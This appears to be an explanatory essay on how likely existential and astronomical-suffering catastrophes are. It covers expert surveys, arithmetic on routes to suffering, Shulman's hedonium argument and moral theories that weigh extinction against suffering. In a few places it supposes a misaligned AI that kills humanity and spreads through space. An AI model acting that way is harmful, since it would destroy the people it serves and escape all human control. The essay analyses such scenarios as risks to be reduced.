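Every probability in this field is somebody's judgment, because there are no past cases of human extinction or astronomical suffering to count. Researchers have collected many such judgments about existential risk but hardly any about suffering risk, so discussion of suffering risk depends mostly on general arguments about how the future is likely to go.

### Recent estimates of existential risk

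In February 2026, the organizers of a gathering for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the mean estimate was 34.1 per cent and the median was 25 per cent. The middle half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent. Nine people said 70 per cent or more, which helps explain why the mean is higher than the median.

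The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war, pandemics and any other cause. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction alone below 10 per cent and thought a disempowered humanity might still have a good future. Another would not have counted a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if no humans like us were left. By Bostrom's definition, losing power is an existential catastrophe only if most of the future's value is lost too, so part of that 25 per cent may not be existential risk.

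The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). For each of two scenarios, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population died within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimates.

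| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Someone who held these views and thought the two scenarios equally likely, with nothing in between, would put the chance by 2100 at 6 per cent. The forecasters considered rapid progress more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that any disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller ones to prompt protective rules first. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30 per cent in the slow one.

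In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Each expert rated only the AI risks they knew about, from a list of 24, by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate, for AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5 per cent, falling to 12 per cent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

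These numbers are much higher than the institute's 1 per cent for 2030, but the Delphi study counted much smaller events as "catastrophic". An event qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The category also included authoritarian lock-in, which could be an existential catastrophe if it were global and permanent. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

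Saeri and colleagues warn that catastrophes from the 18 risks are probably correlated, so it would also be a mistake to combine their probabilities as if they were independent. If they were independent, a 10 per cent chance of each would make at least one catastrophe 85 per cent likely. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask anyone for the combined probability.

### How much depends on who answers

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The organizers of a public event at Harvard later asked their audience nearly the same question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's mean answer before the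 event was 50.5 per cent.

The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference. The Harvard question also included the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced for more than two years in the meantime. Selection is probably at least as strong at a gathering for leaders in existential risk, since few people devote their careers to a danger they consider negligible. They have thought about the subject longer than most, and their estimates may be right, but their median of 25 per cent doesn't represent the opinion of AI researchers in general.

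People who refuse to answer can also distort a survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because many of them seemed to adopt the outlook of people who fear AI doom. If others with his views did the same, the results exaggerate researchers' concern. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group tried to prevent this by writing to every author it could contact from leading publications, obscuring the topic in the invitation, paying participants and sending many reminders. Those measures would not have persuaded someone like Dietterich to stay, since he objected to the questions themselves.

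People who know a lot about AI are also not necessarily good at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no record of accurate predictions, and cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. They also report that an earlier forecasting tournament produced an estimate of about 3 per cent for the probability of human extinction from AI this century. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to forecasts for 2100.

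Some individual estimates are much higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent without saying by when. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The two estimates can't be ranked because Williams's has a condition and a deadline that Irving's lacks.

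These estimates vary too widely, and the questions behind them differ too much, for an average to be meaningful. They still show that many people who study AI consider an existential catastrophe this century a serious possibility.

### The missing numbers for suffering risk

None of the three recent surveys asked about astronomical suffering. A person who predicts "permanent disempowerment" might be imagining a tormented population or a comfortable one. Saeri and colleagues included the welfare of AI systems among their 24 risks, but their scale had no category for harm to AI systems, and the experts found the question hard to interpret. The researchers left the ratings out of their main figures and caution that the low scores don't mean the risk is unimportant.

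People who work on suffering risks tend to compare their probability with that of extinction instead of giving percentages, and the comparisons conflict. DiGiovanni writes that the worst suffering risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Sotala and Gloor argue that suffering risks are comparable to extinction in both probability and severity, and Max Daniel said in a 2017 talk that they were not much less likely than extinction from AI.

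Part of the conflict comes from the definition of "suffering risk". 80,000 Hours thinks the future is very likely to contain suffering, possibly far more than Earth has ever seen, because there may be many more individuals. But it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction. Someone who agreed with both claims might call suffering risks probable or improbable, depending on which outcome they meant.

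80,000 Hours says it doesn't know how likely suffering risks are, partly because the subject is neglected. It believes fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing them. DiGiovanni describes a deeper problem called cluelessness. The probability of a catastrophe in the distant future may depend heavily on things that people today can't foresee, and an unpredictable event could turn a good influence into a bad one. He thinks the problem is less severe for conditions that could become locked in fairly soon, because forecasters would need to predict only the next few decades. It might still be hard to tell which of those conditions would eventually lead to more suffering.

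The closest thing to survey evidence is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts conducted in early 2025. The median respondent was 90 per cent confident that computers capable of experience are possible in principle, and the group put the probability that they will ever exist at 73 per cent. Assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, respondents then rated the combined welfare of all digital minds ten years later on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral. The median rating was 5 and the mean 4.4, and a fifth of the 52 people who answered expected a negative balance.

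The 20 per cent figure is the share of respondents who expected a negative balance, not a probability that any of them gave for a suffering catastrophe. A slightly positive balance could still include enormous suffering, and a negative balance might involve far less than astronomical suffering. Ten years would be too short to populate other star systems, although the median respondent thought that digital minds could match the welfare capacity of a billion people within five years. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds especially likely or important.

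### Ten unlikely routes

Because so few numerical estimates exist, people argue about probability indirectly. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor claim that astronomical suffering could be fairly likely even if every particular scenario is improbable, because any one of them would be enough. The suffering might come from worker programs, simulations, threats, a cruel ruler or a reversed goal. They cite psychological research in which people underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen, and sometimes judged it less likely than one of those events alone.

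If there were ten independent routes to astronomical suffering, each with a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If the routes were fully correlated, so that either all of them happened or none did, the chance would be 1 per cent.

The real routes are probably somewhere in between, because many share a requirement, such as digital minds that can feel. The table below keeps each route's overall probability at 1 per cent and assumes that the routes are independent once the shared requirement is met.

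| How the ten routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% |
| All need something that is 50% likely | 9.1% |
| All need something that is 5% likely | 4.5% |
| Fully correlated | 1% |

When several outcomes share a requirement, their total probability cannot be higher than the probability of that requirement. This limit matters a great deal if the requirement is unlikely to be met, but hardly at all if it is likely.

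The arithmetic is correct, but 1 per cent may not be the right probability for each route. Each route is a chain of events. If a route has five steps and each has an even chance, its probability is about 3 per cent. If each step has a one in four chance, the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the chance that at least one of ten such independent routes occurs is about 1 per cent.

The number of routes also depends on how finely someone describes them. Splitting one scenario into ten versions shouldn't make it more probable, but a cautious person who gives every item on a list at least 1 per cent will get a higher total from a longer list. Althaus and Gloor are right that a reader shouldn't dismiss the whole category after finding each example far-fetched, but their argument is much less useful for estimating a probability.

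### Do failed utopias usually contain suffering?

Good outcomes need many things to go right. Sotala and Gloor call this the Anna Karenina principle, after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which happy families are all alike but unhappy ones differ. If a very good future depends on ten independent conditions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is about 35 per cent.

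The other 65 per cent need not involve much suffering. A lifeless galaxy and a contented society that never left Earth would both be failed utopias. Astronomical suffering requires minds that can feel, something that keeps them in pain, and the resources to support them in vast numbers. DiGiovanni suggests, plausibly, that a massive increase in suffering is still a relatively simple condition compared with a utopia, but an empty universe is simpler than either. The principle therefore gives us more reason to think that utopia is improbable than that astronomical suffering is probable.

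### Looking away from horrors

Psychology may also distort the estimates. Althaus and Gloor think people underestimate horrifying possibilities because they flinch from them. They point to optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate the chance of good events and underestimate that of bad ones. Trying to prevent vast suffering requires thinking about it regularly, which can be depressing, while working toward a utopia is inspiring. Preventing extinction appeals to the wish to save oneself and one's family, but the victims of a suffering catastrophe might be distant, unfamiliar or very small minds that arouse little sympathy.

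All of this is a reason to distrust people who are sure that nothing so terrible could happen, but it doesn't make the terrible outcomes likely. Other biases may lead people to overestimate the risk. Horrifying scenarios are easy to remember, and the people who study them are self-selected, like the audience at Harvard.

### Hardly anyone wants suffering

The simplest reason for optimism is that almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake, while nearly everyone wants happiness for themselves and usually for others too. Bostrom made a related argument in 2003, that a civilization able to settle space on a massive scale would probably also be able to give its members lives worth living. Sotala and Gloor reply that people don't always use such abilities, citing an estimate that 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food produced was wasted.

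Ordinary human motives make it unlikely that a whole civilization would choose agony. They offer less protection against suffering that is a by-product of something people want, since preventing it would depend on how much people were willing to give up. They offer no protection against a misaligned AI that doesn't share those motives.

### Shulman's argument

Carl Shulman offers a more ambitious argument that happiness will dominate. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, which he calls "hedonium". "Dolorium" is the equivalent for pain. Both would be so much more efficient than ordinary minds that they could outweigh everything else a civilization contained. The balance of pleasure over pain would then be roughly:

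*R*ₕ*H* − *R*𝒹*D*

Here *R*ₕ and *R*𝒹 are the amounts of energy that go into hedonium and dolorium, and *H* and *D* are the amounts of pleasure and pain that each produces per unit of energy. Shulman assumes by default that *H* equals *D*. Evolution may have made the pain of a deadly injury stronger than the pleasure of sex, because an animal loses more offspring by dying than it gains from a single mating. A designer would not need to copy that imbalance. If *H* equals *D*, pleasure outweighs pain whenever hedonium gets more energy than dolorium. Even quite weak benevolence might ensure this, as might some individuals' wish to turn themselves into hedonium.

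In an invented example, a civilization has 100 units of energy. It uses 1 unit on hedonium, which produces 1,000 units of happiness per unit of energy, and 0.1 on dolorium, which produces suffering at the same rate. The other 98.9 units support ordinary, mildly unhappy minds, which produce 1 unit of suffering per unit of energy. Happiness exceeds suffering by about 801 units (1,000 − 100 − 98.9), but the civilization still contains about 199 units of suffering, more than half of it in the dolorium. If the civilization covered a galaxy, this would be a suffering catastrophe by the usual definition.

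Sotala and Gloor accept that the argument makes it less likely that suffering will outweigh happiness, unless a ruler without compassion prevents anyone from creating optimized happiness. But they think astronomical suffering becomes more likely if optimized suffering is possible, since somebody might create optimized suffering to extort people who care about preventing it.

Knutsson (2017) doubts that the claim *H* = *D* has a clear meaning. He compares it to asking whether a machine could produce more "fearons" of fear or "pridons" of pride per joule, which nobody could answer without knowing what each unit meant. He adds that machines optimized for pain might be cheaper or easier to build, even if they were no more energy-efficient. In a reply published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding questions whether the best pleasure could be as intense as the worst suffering. On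 some Epicurean views, pleasure is greatest when pain is completely absent, so nothing could be as good as torture is bad.

A reader of Shulman's post also objected that horrific pain is easy to cause, by stimulating the right nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that this too is a product of evolution. An injury has a definite location that nerves can detect, and most good things do not, but artificial minds need not work that way.

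Another reader argued that hedonium and dolorium would tend to appear in the same futures. If a powerful group wanted to create hedonium, its rivals could extort resources from it by threatening to create dolorium. If everyone cared only about surviving and spreading, neither would be common, because making either would use resources that competitors put into growth. This is a serious problem for Shulman's argument, because the benevolence that was supposed to make happiness dominate would also give others a reason to threaten suffering.

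Althaus and Gloor concede that happiness could also arise by accident, but they argue that fewer arrangements of matter would contain something we value highly than would contain strong suffering. Their example is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance from randomly moving particles. Few people would care much if it had a few seconds of bliss, but many might be troubled if it had a few seconds of agony. This shows that people apply different standards to pleasure and pain, but not that accidents would produce pain more often.

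### A million to one

Althaus and Gloor report that notable members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, privately estimated the ratio of expected future happiness to expected future suffering at 1,000,000 to 1. Althaus and Gloor consider this far too high, but they agree that the ratio is greater than one, and plausibly quite a bit greater, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count as about equally important. They add that a ratio seems meaningless without a rate for comparing the two.

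Their main objection is that such confidence would require an enormous amount of evidence. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a wonderful future and a 0.1 per cent chance of a future that contains as much suffering as the wonderful one contains happiness. The ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering is then 500 to 1. For it to reach a million to one, the chance of the terrible future would have to be one in two million. It is hard to see how anyone could know that, especially when technology has so far increased the suffering that people inflict on animals.

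A ratio near a million is easier to defend if good futures would contain much more happiness than bad ones would contain suffering. This could happen if people deliberately create optimized happiness, while suffering arises only as an inefficient by-product. If the difference were a factor of 1,000, the same probabilities would give a ratio of 500,000 to 1. But an optimist who relies on this has to be almost certain that nobody will ever create optimized suffering.

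The ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering can be high even when suffering is likely. Suppose that, out of 100 equally likely futures, one contains 10,000 units of happiness, 60 contain 10 units of suffering each, and 39 are empty. Expected happiness is 100 units and expected suffering is 6, so the ratio is about 17 to 1, although a future with suffering is 60 times as likely as a happy one. Althaus and Gloor similarly think that a few improbable but immensely happy futures account for most expected happiness. The ratio matters for deciding what to work on, but it can't replace an estimate of how likely a suffering catastrophe is.

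### What evidence could change the estimates

A convincing theory of consciousness would probably change the estimates most. If it showed that programs can't feel, it would shrink both sides of the ratio and rule out several routes to astronomical suffering. Proof that even very simple programs can feel would raise the estimates.

The future of factory farming will test Ben West's claim that people are lazy rather than evil. If cheaper cell-grown meat closes the farms, optimists will have a strong precedent, but if the farms survive anyway, there will be less reason to trust people's good intentions. Experiments in which AI systems bargain with one another could show how often they make threats and carry them out, though much more powerful systems may behave differently from those in the laboratory.

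Better surveys would help too. Researchers could ask separately about futures with more suffering than Earth's whole history and futures worse than extinction. They could also ask about nearer events and see whose predictions come true. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within ten years of the first one, and limited support for giving them full civil rights. Researchers could check that forecast long before anyone settles another star system, if people can agree on when the first digital mind arrived.

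## If the two aims conflict, which risk should be reduced first?

Preventing human extinction keeps both good and terrible futures possible. A measure may therefore lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of astronomical suffering, or vice versa, and someone who wants to avoid both will need some way to compare the two risks.

Any conflict is between reducing suffering risks and reducing extinction risk, which is only one kind of existential risk. A future full of torment would also destroy humanity's potential, so people who try to prevent every kind of existential catastrophe are already trying to prevent the worst suffering catastrophes, but they still have to decide how to divide their effort between those and extinction.

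### A trade-off with invented numbers

Suppose that the future can turn out in only three ways, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. Humanity goes extinct with probability 0.20. With probability 0.79 it gets a good future worth 0.1, roughly what MacAskill expects if humanity survives. With probability 0.01 it gets a future of vast suffering, which has a negative value *v*. The expected value of the future is then:

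0.20 × 0 + 0.79 × 0.1 + 0.01 × *v* = 0.079 + 0.01*v*

Suppose the probabilities are 0.79 for a good future, 0.20 for extinction and 0.01 for a future of suffering, and their values are 1, 0 and *v*, where *v* is negative. If the risk of extinction were eliminated and its probability divided between the other two outcomes in proportion, 79 to 1, the probability of the good future would rise to 0.9875 and that of the suffering future to 0.0125. Expected value would change by 0.1975 + 0.0025*v*. Replacing the suffering future with an empty universe would instead raise expected value by −0.01*v*, which is positive because *v* is negative.

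| Value of the suffering future (*v*) | Expected value at the start | Change if nobody need fear extinction | Change if nobody need fear the suffering future |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.069 | +0.01725 | +0.01 |
| −5 | 0.029 | +0.00725 | +0.05 |
| −10 | −0.021 | −0.00525 | +0.10 |

If the suffering future is as bad as the best feasible future is good (a value of −1), eliminating extinction does more good than eliminating the suffering future. If it is five times as bad (−5), eliminating the suffering future does about seven times as much good as eliminating extinction. If it is ten times as bad (−10), preventing extinction makes the expected future worse.

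If the good future is worth 0.1, reducing the risk of the terrible future takes priority over preventing extinction once the terrible future is worth less than about −1.6. Preventing extinction stops being worthwhile at −7.9. If humanity survives, the good future is 79 times as likely as the terrible one, so their expected values cancel out when the terrible future is 79 times as bad as the good one is good (79 × 0.1 = 7.9).

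In this example, there are 20 percentage points of extinction risk to remove, but only one of suffering risk. Even if the suffering future is valued at −1, removing a point of suffering risk does more than eleven times as much good as removing a point of extinction risk. Reducing suffering risk would therefore be the better use of effort unless each point was more than eleven times as hard to remove.

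The break-even also depends on what kind of future a rescued humanity would get. If the recklessness that nearly killed everyone persisted, the chance of the suffering future might double from 1 in 80 to 1 in 40, and the break-even would then be −3.9. If the rescue made people more careful, the suffering future would have to be worse than −7.9 before preventing extinction did harm.

People who agreed on all the probabilities could still disagree about *v*, which depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Moral theories differ widely on this.

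### Counting happiness and suffering equally

Classical utilitarians add up the happiness in a future and subtract the suffering. Sotala and Gloor explain that classical utilitarians may consider 10²⁰ miserable lives exactly as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. If the worst future is as bad as the best is good, *v* is −1, and extinction is the larger problem in the example. A future in which suffering arose as a by-product would probably be less bad than the worst one, since nobody would be trying to produce as much pain as possible. Classical utilitarians would rather avoid astronomical suffering, but they might accept it if even more happiness could not be created without it.

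This view gives equal weight to everyone's experiences, including those of people who will never exist if humanity dies out. It also resembles how people treat their own lives, putting up with pain for the sake of later joy.

But a person who puts up with pain for later joy gets the joy, whereas in a population one being may suffer while another benefits. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showed that letting one being's benefit outweigh another's suffering can lead to what he called the "Very Repugnant Conclusion". Suppose one world has a billion people who never suffer and whose wonderful lives are worth 100 units each. In another, ten billion people live in agony at −100 each and 20 trillion have lives barely worth living at 0.1 each. The first world has a total of 100 billion units. The second has 2 trillion minus 1 trillion, or 1 trillion, so a classical utilitarian has to call it ten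 times as good.

Defenders reply that we can't intuitively grasp how much 20 trillion slightly good lives add up to. That may be true, but the same problem applies to ten billion lives in agony.

### Extra weight for the worst off

Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. They would rather slightly relieve a person's agony than make a comfortable person happier by the same amount. This is a common reason for helping the needy first, and prioritarians can still value happiness. If the worst misery counts ten times as much as classical utilitarians think, a *v* of −1 becomes −10. Sotala and Gloor add that prioritarians may have special reason to worry about future technologies, which could create states of mind worse than any present brains can produce.

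Prioritarianism alone doesn't determine how much extra weight to give suffering, and a prioritarian has no obvious way to choose. In the example, doubling the weight of suffering is enough to make preventing the suffering future the first priority, and multiplying it by eight makes preventing extinction harmful.

The extra weight also seems odd when a choice concerns only one person. Suppose a hermit could take a gamble that is better for him on average but might leave him badly off. A prioritarian may have to say that taking it would be worse, even though it is a sensible choice given his own interests.

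### Neutrality about new happy people

Many people think it is good to make existing people happier but neither good nor bad to create new happy people. In Sotala and Gloor's example, someone with this intuition would rather help a million people who are in pain than create ten million happy ones. On this view, existing in misery is bad for a person, even though never existing is bad for no one. Nearly all the value of the good future then doesn't count, since most of its inhabitants don't exist yet.

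Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that 7.6 billion people were alive when it was written, and that most of us would count so many premature deaths as a considerable harm even if future happiness didn't matter. But a suffering catastrophe could have far more victims. Suppose that saving eight billion people carries a 1-in-80 chance of leading to such a catastrophe, and that a miserable life is as bad as a premature death. The rescue would then do more expected harm than good if the catastrophe involved more than 640 billion miserable lives (8 billion × 80). By Bostrom's figures, a single star could support vastly more lives than that.

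The view that creating a happy person is neutral is hard to make consistent. Suppose we could create a person with a wellbeing of 50, create the same person with a wellbeing of 80, or create nobody. If creating a happy person is neutral, each life is as good as creating nobody, so the two lives must be equally good. But the life at 80 is plainly better. Sotala and Gloor cite Greaves, who thinks it is remarkably hard to find any acceptable theory that captures neutrality. Theories by David Benatar and Christoph Fehige avoid the problem, but they treat a new life as neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desires, which implies that creating any real person makes the world worse.

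### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

On some views, no finite number is low enough for *v*, because no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. People who hold these views would reject any increase in the probability of such suffering for the sake of more happiness.

DiGiovanni defends this position with the principle that a world in which everyone flourishes and nobody suffers can't be worse than one in which vast numbers of beings experience nothing but agony, however many other beings live there too. This principle rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Counting suffering ten or a hundred times as heavily as happiness would not rule it out, because enough slightly good lives could always outweigh the suffering.

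A critic can respond that if happiness can make up for a pinprick but not for torture, and pain increases in small steps from one to the other, there must be some intensity at which happiness can no longer make up for it. Enough happiness could then compensate for a million people in pain just below that intensity, but no amount could compensate for one person in pain slightly above it. It is hard to believe that such a small difference in pain matters that much.

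Another objection to this view is that it implies we should prefer a mediocre world to a near-utopia with even the slightest extra chance of torture. Defenders answer that classical utilitarianism has the opposite problem, since it implies we should prefer a world of pure agony to a world of bliss if the first comes with a tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous joy. Both implications are hard to accept, so this problem isn't a reason to choose one theory over the other.

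### Would suffering-focused views welcome extinction?

Because an empty universe contains no suffering, critics argue that anyone with a strongly suffering-focused view ought to welcome extinction, and even cause it if they could do so painlessly. Many people would consider this implication enough to refute the view.

DiGiovanni gives several reasons why people who want to reduce suffering should not try to cause extinction. Violence would discredit their cause. They have good reason to cooperate with people whose values differ from their own. An attempt might fail and leave survivors in a more brutal world. Common sense and moral uncertainty also weigh heavily against such extreme acts.

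These reasons settle what anyone should do in practice. They answer the theoretical charge less well, because most of them would not apply if the method were painless, secret and certain to work. Someone who also believes in a right not to be killed can reject extinction by killing even in that case.

The charge also applies to people who don't give suffering special weight. A classical utilitarian would, in principle, have to approve of painlessly killing everyone to make room for happier beings. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that the usual theories of value can also favor extinction if people give the worst cases more weight than expected value does. In the example, doubling the weight of the 1-in-80 chance of the suffering future has the same effect as doubling that chance, so survival would be worse than extinction if *v* were below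 −3.9.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from Forethought, argues that a ceiling on value would have a similar implication. Badness doesn't seem to have a matching limit, since a hell ten times as large plausibly seems ten times as bad. If a common-sense utopia is already close to the ceiling, then a chance of more than about 1 in 10²² that someone would use all the accessible stars to create suffering would give humanity's survival negative expected value, which few people who find a ceiling intuitive would expect.

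### Rights and the ethics of imposing risk

Some people would refuse to weigh one being's torment against another's happiness, because they believe that everyone has a right not to be tortured. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025), a philosopher at the Center for Reducing Suffering, reaches similar conclusions without relying on rights. He asks when it is acceptable to expose others to danger. He thinks it is especially hard to justify when the possible harm is extreme, the people in danger haven't consented, and other people would benefit, particularly if they include the decision-maker. It is even harder to justify if the benefit is "pure", meaning that it doesn't relieve anything bad.

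He illustrates this with a driver who slightly increases the danger to pedestrians by rushing an injured person to hospital to save them from chronic pain. Most of us would approve, but we would not if the driver took the same risk only to make someone else's pleasure more intense.

Knutsson objects to a project to settle space and fill it with happy beings because future beings can't consent to it and would risk outcomes worse than any possible today. The victims would also have no chance of the benefit, since a good future and a terrible one would presumably contain different individuals. Knutsson concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least don't increase it.

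But saving people from death prevents a harm rather than merely adding a benefit, so preventing extinction is more like driving to the hospital than driving for pleasure. Knutsson agrees that every involuntary death matters, and that ten billion deaths are worse than ten million. He can reply that the drive to the hospital is acceptable only because the extra danger is slight, whereas a 1-in-80 chance of astronomical suffering is not slight.

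A more general difficulty is that almost everything people do exposes someone to a risk without their consent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the problem of deciding when such exposure is justified the "exemption problem". Parents, for example, expose every child they have to some chance of a terrible life, so a rule against any gamble with future lives might forbid having children. A looser rule would need a limit on acceptable risk, which brings back the problem of choosing a number.

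Some philosophers think extinction would also be bad for reasons unrelated to adding happy lives. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes theorists who believe that humanity's existence has a value of its own. Bostrom quotes Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project that deserves our loyalty. Knutsson replies that any such value must still be weighed against the suffering of individuals, and compares risking severe suffering for its sake to accepting the deaths of innocent people for national glory. His comparison is fair if preserving humanity requires someone else's misery, but it doesn't apply to measures that add to no one's suffering.

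### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is that people acting on behalf of humanity should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Bostrom prefers maxipok, which means maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, to maximin, which means choosing the action with the best worst case. He argues that we can never eliminate existential risk entirely, because the effects of some event in distant space might already be on their way to destroy us. The worst case is therefore imminent extinction whatever we do, and maximin would have us choose the action that is best if that happens. Bostrom says this implies that we should all start partying, which he finds implausible.

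Sotala and Gloor reply that extinction is not the worst case. If a future of torment is worse, maximin recommends trying to avoid that future, which is hardly absurd and may be similar to following maxipok. They don't think their argument refutes maxipok as Bostrom wrote it, because his definition of existential catastrophe can include suffering catastrophes. They object instead that people who discuss existential risk have mostly thought about extinction.

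Extinction isn't the worst case, but maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is still a poor guide. Nobody can make a future of torment impossible, so the worst case is terrible whatever we do. Maximin also ignores probability. Under maximin, making the worst possible torment slightly milder is better than making it a thousand times less likely.

Maxipok has a different weakness. It treats all existential catastrophes alike. In the example, a policy might cut the probability of extinction from 20 to 15 per cent but raise that of the suffering future from 1 to 3 per cent. The probability of an OK outcome would rise from 79 to 82 per cent, so maxipok would favor the policy. But even if *v* is only −1, expected value would fall from 0.069 to 0.052.

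Maxipok also ignores differences between OK outcomes. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines that terrorists could soon use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, which would make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable. The article divides the effect of such a choice into two parts:

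change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 stands for the world without the government, and 1 for the world with it. If *K*₀ is 1, the first part is a gain of 0.01 from greater safety, and the second is a loss of 0.05 from a worse future. The government therefore does more harm than good, but someone who followed maxipok would choose it. The formula also counts every existential catastrophe as equally bad, so it would need a third part to distinguish an empty universe from one full of suffering.

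Maxipok would be more reliable if almost every future was either excellent or close to worthless. Bostrom has suggested that the concept of existential risk is most useful under roughly those conditions, when outcomes tend to be either very good or very bad. In a discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a commenter correctly objected that a rule of thumb can't be true or false, but it can still lead to bad decisions. Maxipok is likely to do so when catastrophes differ greatly in how bad they are.

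### Is preventing extinction good on balance?

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, a 2018 essay by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, makes the most thorough case for a positive answer. They first imagined spreading life as it is today across space, and found no clear answer. Farmed land animals outnumber people three or four to one, wild animals are far more numerous, and many of both may have bad lives. In a simple model, the total was positive if each creature counted in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counted in proportion to the square root of that number. With square roots, an animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a hundredth of a human.

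Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what powerful future beings will want. These beings might value what we would value after long reflection, or they might care about things we consider neutral, but they seem very unlikely to value exactly what we consider terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz therefore expect deliberate efforts to do more good than harm, though they accept that side effects could be devastating.

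DiGiovanni objects that reflection may itself be biased. Species and cultures that want life to spread are more likely to survive than those that don't, so the civilizations that remain may approve of spreading life even when it creates a great deal of suffering. He also thinks many people who expect a good future overlook that good lives need many things to go right, while intense pain is enough to make a life terrible. The second objection matters less to someone who thinks pleasure alone makes a life good.

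If humanity died out, another species might evolve on Earth and settle space, or aliens might settle the regions humans would have reached. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect human descendants to share more of our values than either of these would. So even people who expect a human future to be bad might prefer it to one shaped by another species or aliens.

DiGiovanni replies that this depends on how likely the alternative is and how much worse it would be. Let *p* be the probability that others would settle space if humanity went extinct, and suppose their future would be *x* times as bad as ours. Someone who expects a human future to be bad should prefer it to extinction only if *x* is greater than 1/*p*. If *p* is a quarter, the others' future would have to be more than four times as bad as ours.

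If a misaligned AI killed everyone and then spread through space, *p* would be close to 1, and the AI's future would only have to be slightly worse than ours for the argument to work. In the earlier example, preventing extinction lowered expected value at −10, but only because extinction was given a value of zero. If more than about one in 380 extinctions were caused by an AI that went on to create the suffering future, preventing extinction would raise expected value again. Brauner and Grosse-Holz believe that nearly all moral views would favor a future based on human values over one run by an AI with arbitrary values. DiGiovanni very tentatively suspects that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Their disagreement about AI is partly about facts, so better moral arguments alone wouldn't resolve it.

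Future people might also rescue beings already suffering elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that such rescues could prevent more suffering than humanity would create, assuming that people spend 40 times as much on doing good as on doing harm. DiGiovanni thinks we should assume a ratio of at most 10 to 1, and that change alone reverses the result. Nobody knows the real ratio or whether such beings exist, so neither estimate should carry much weight.

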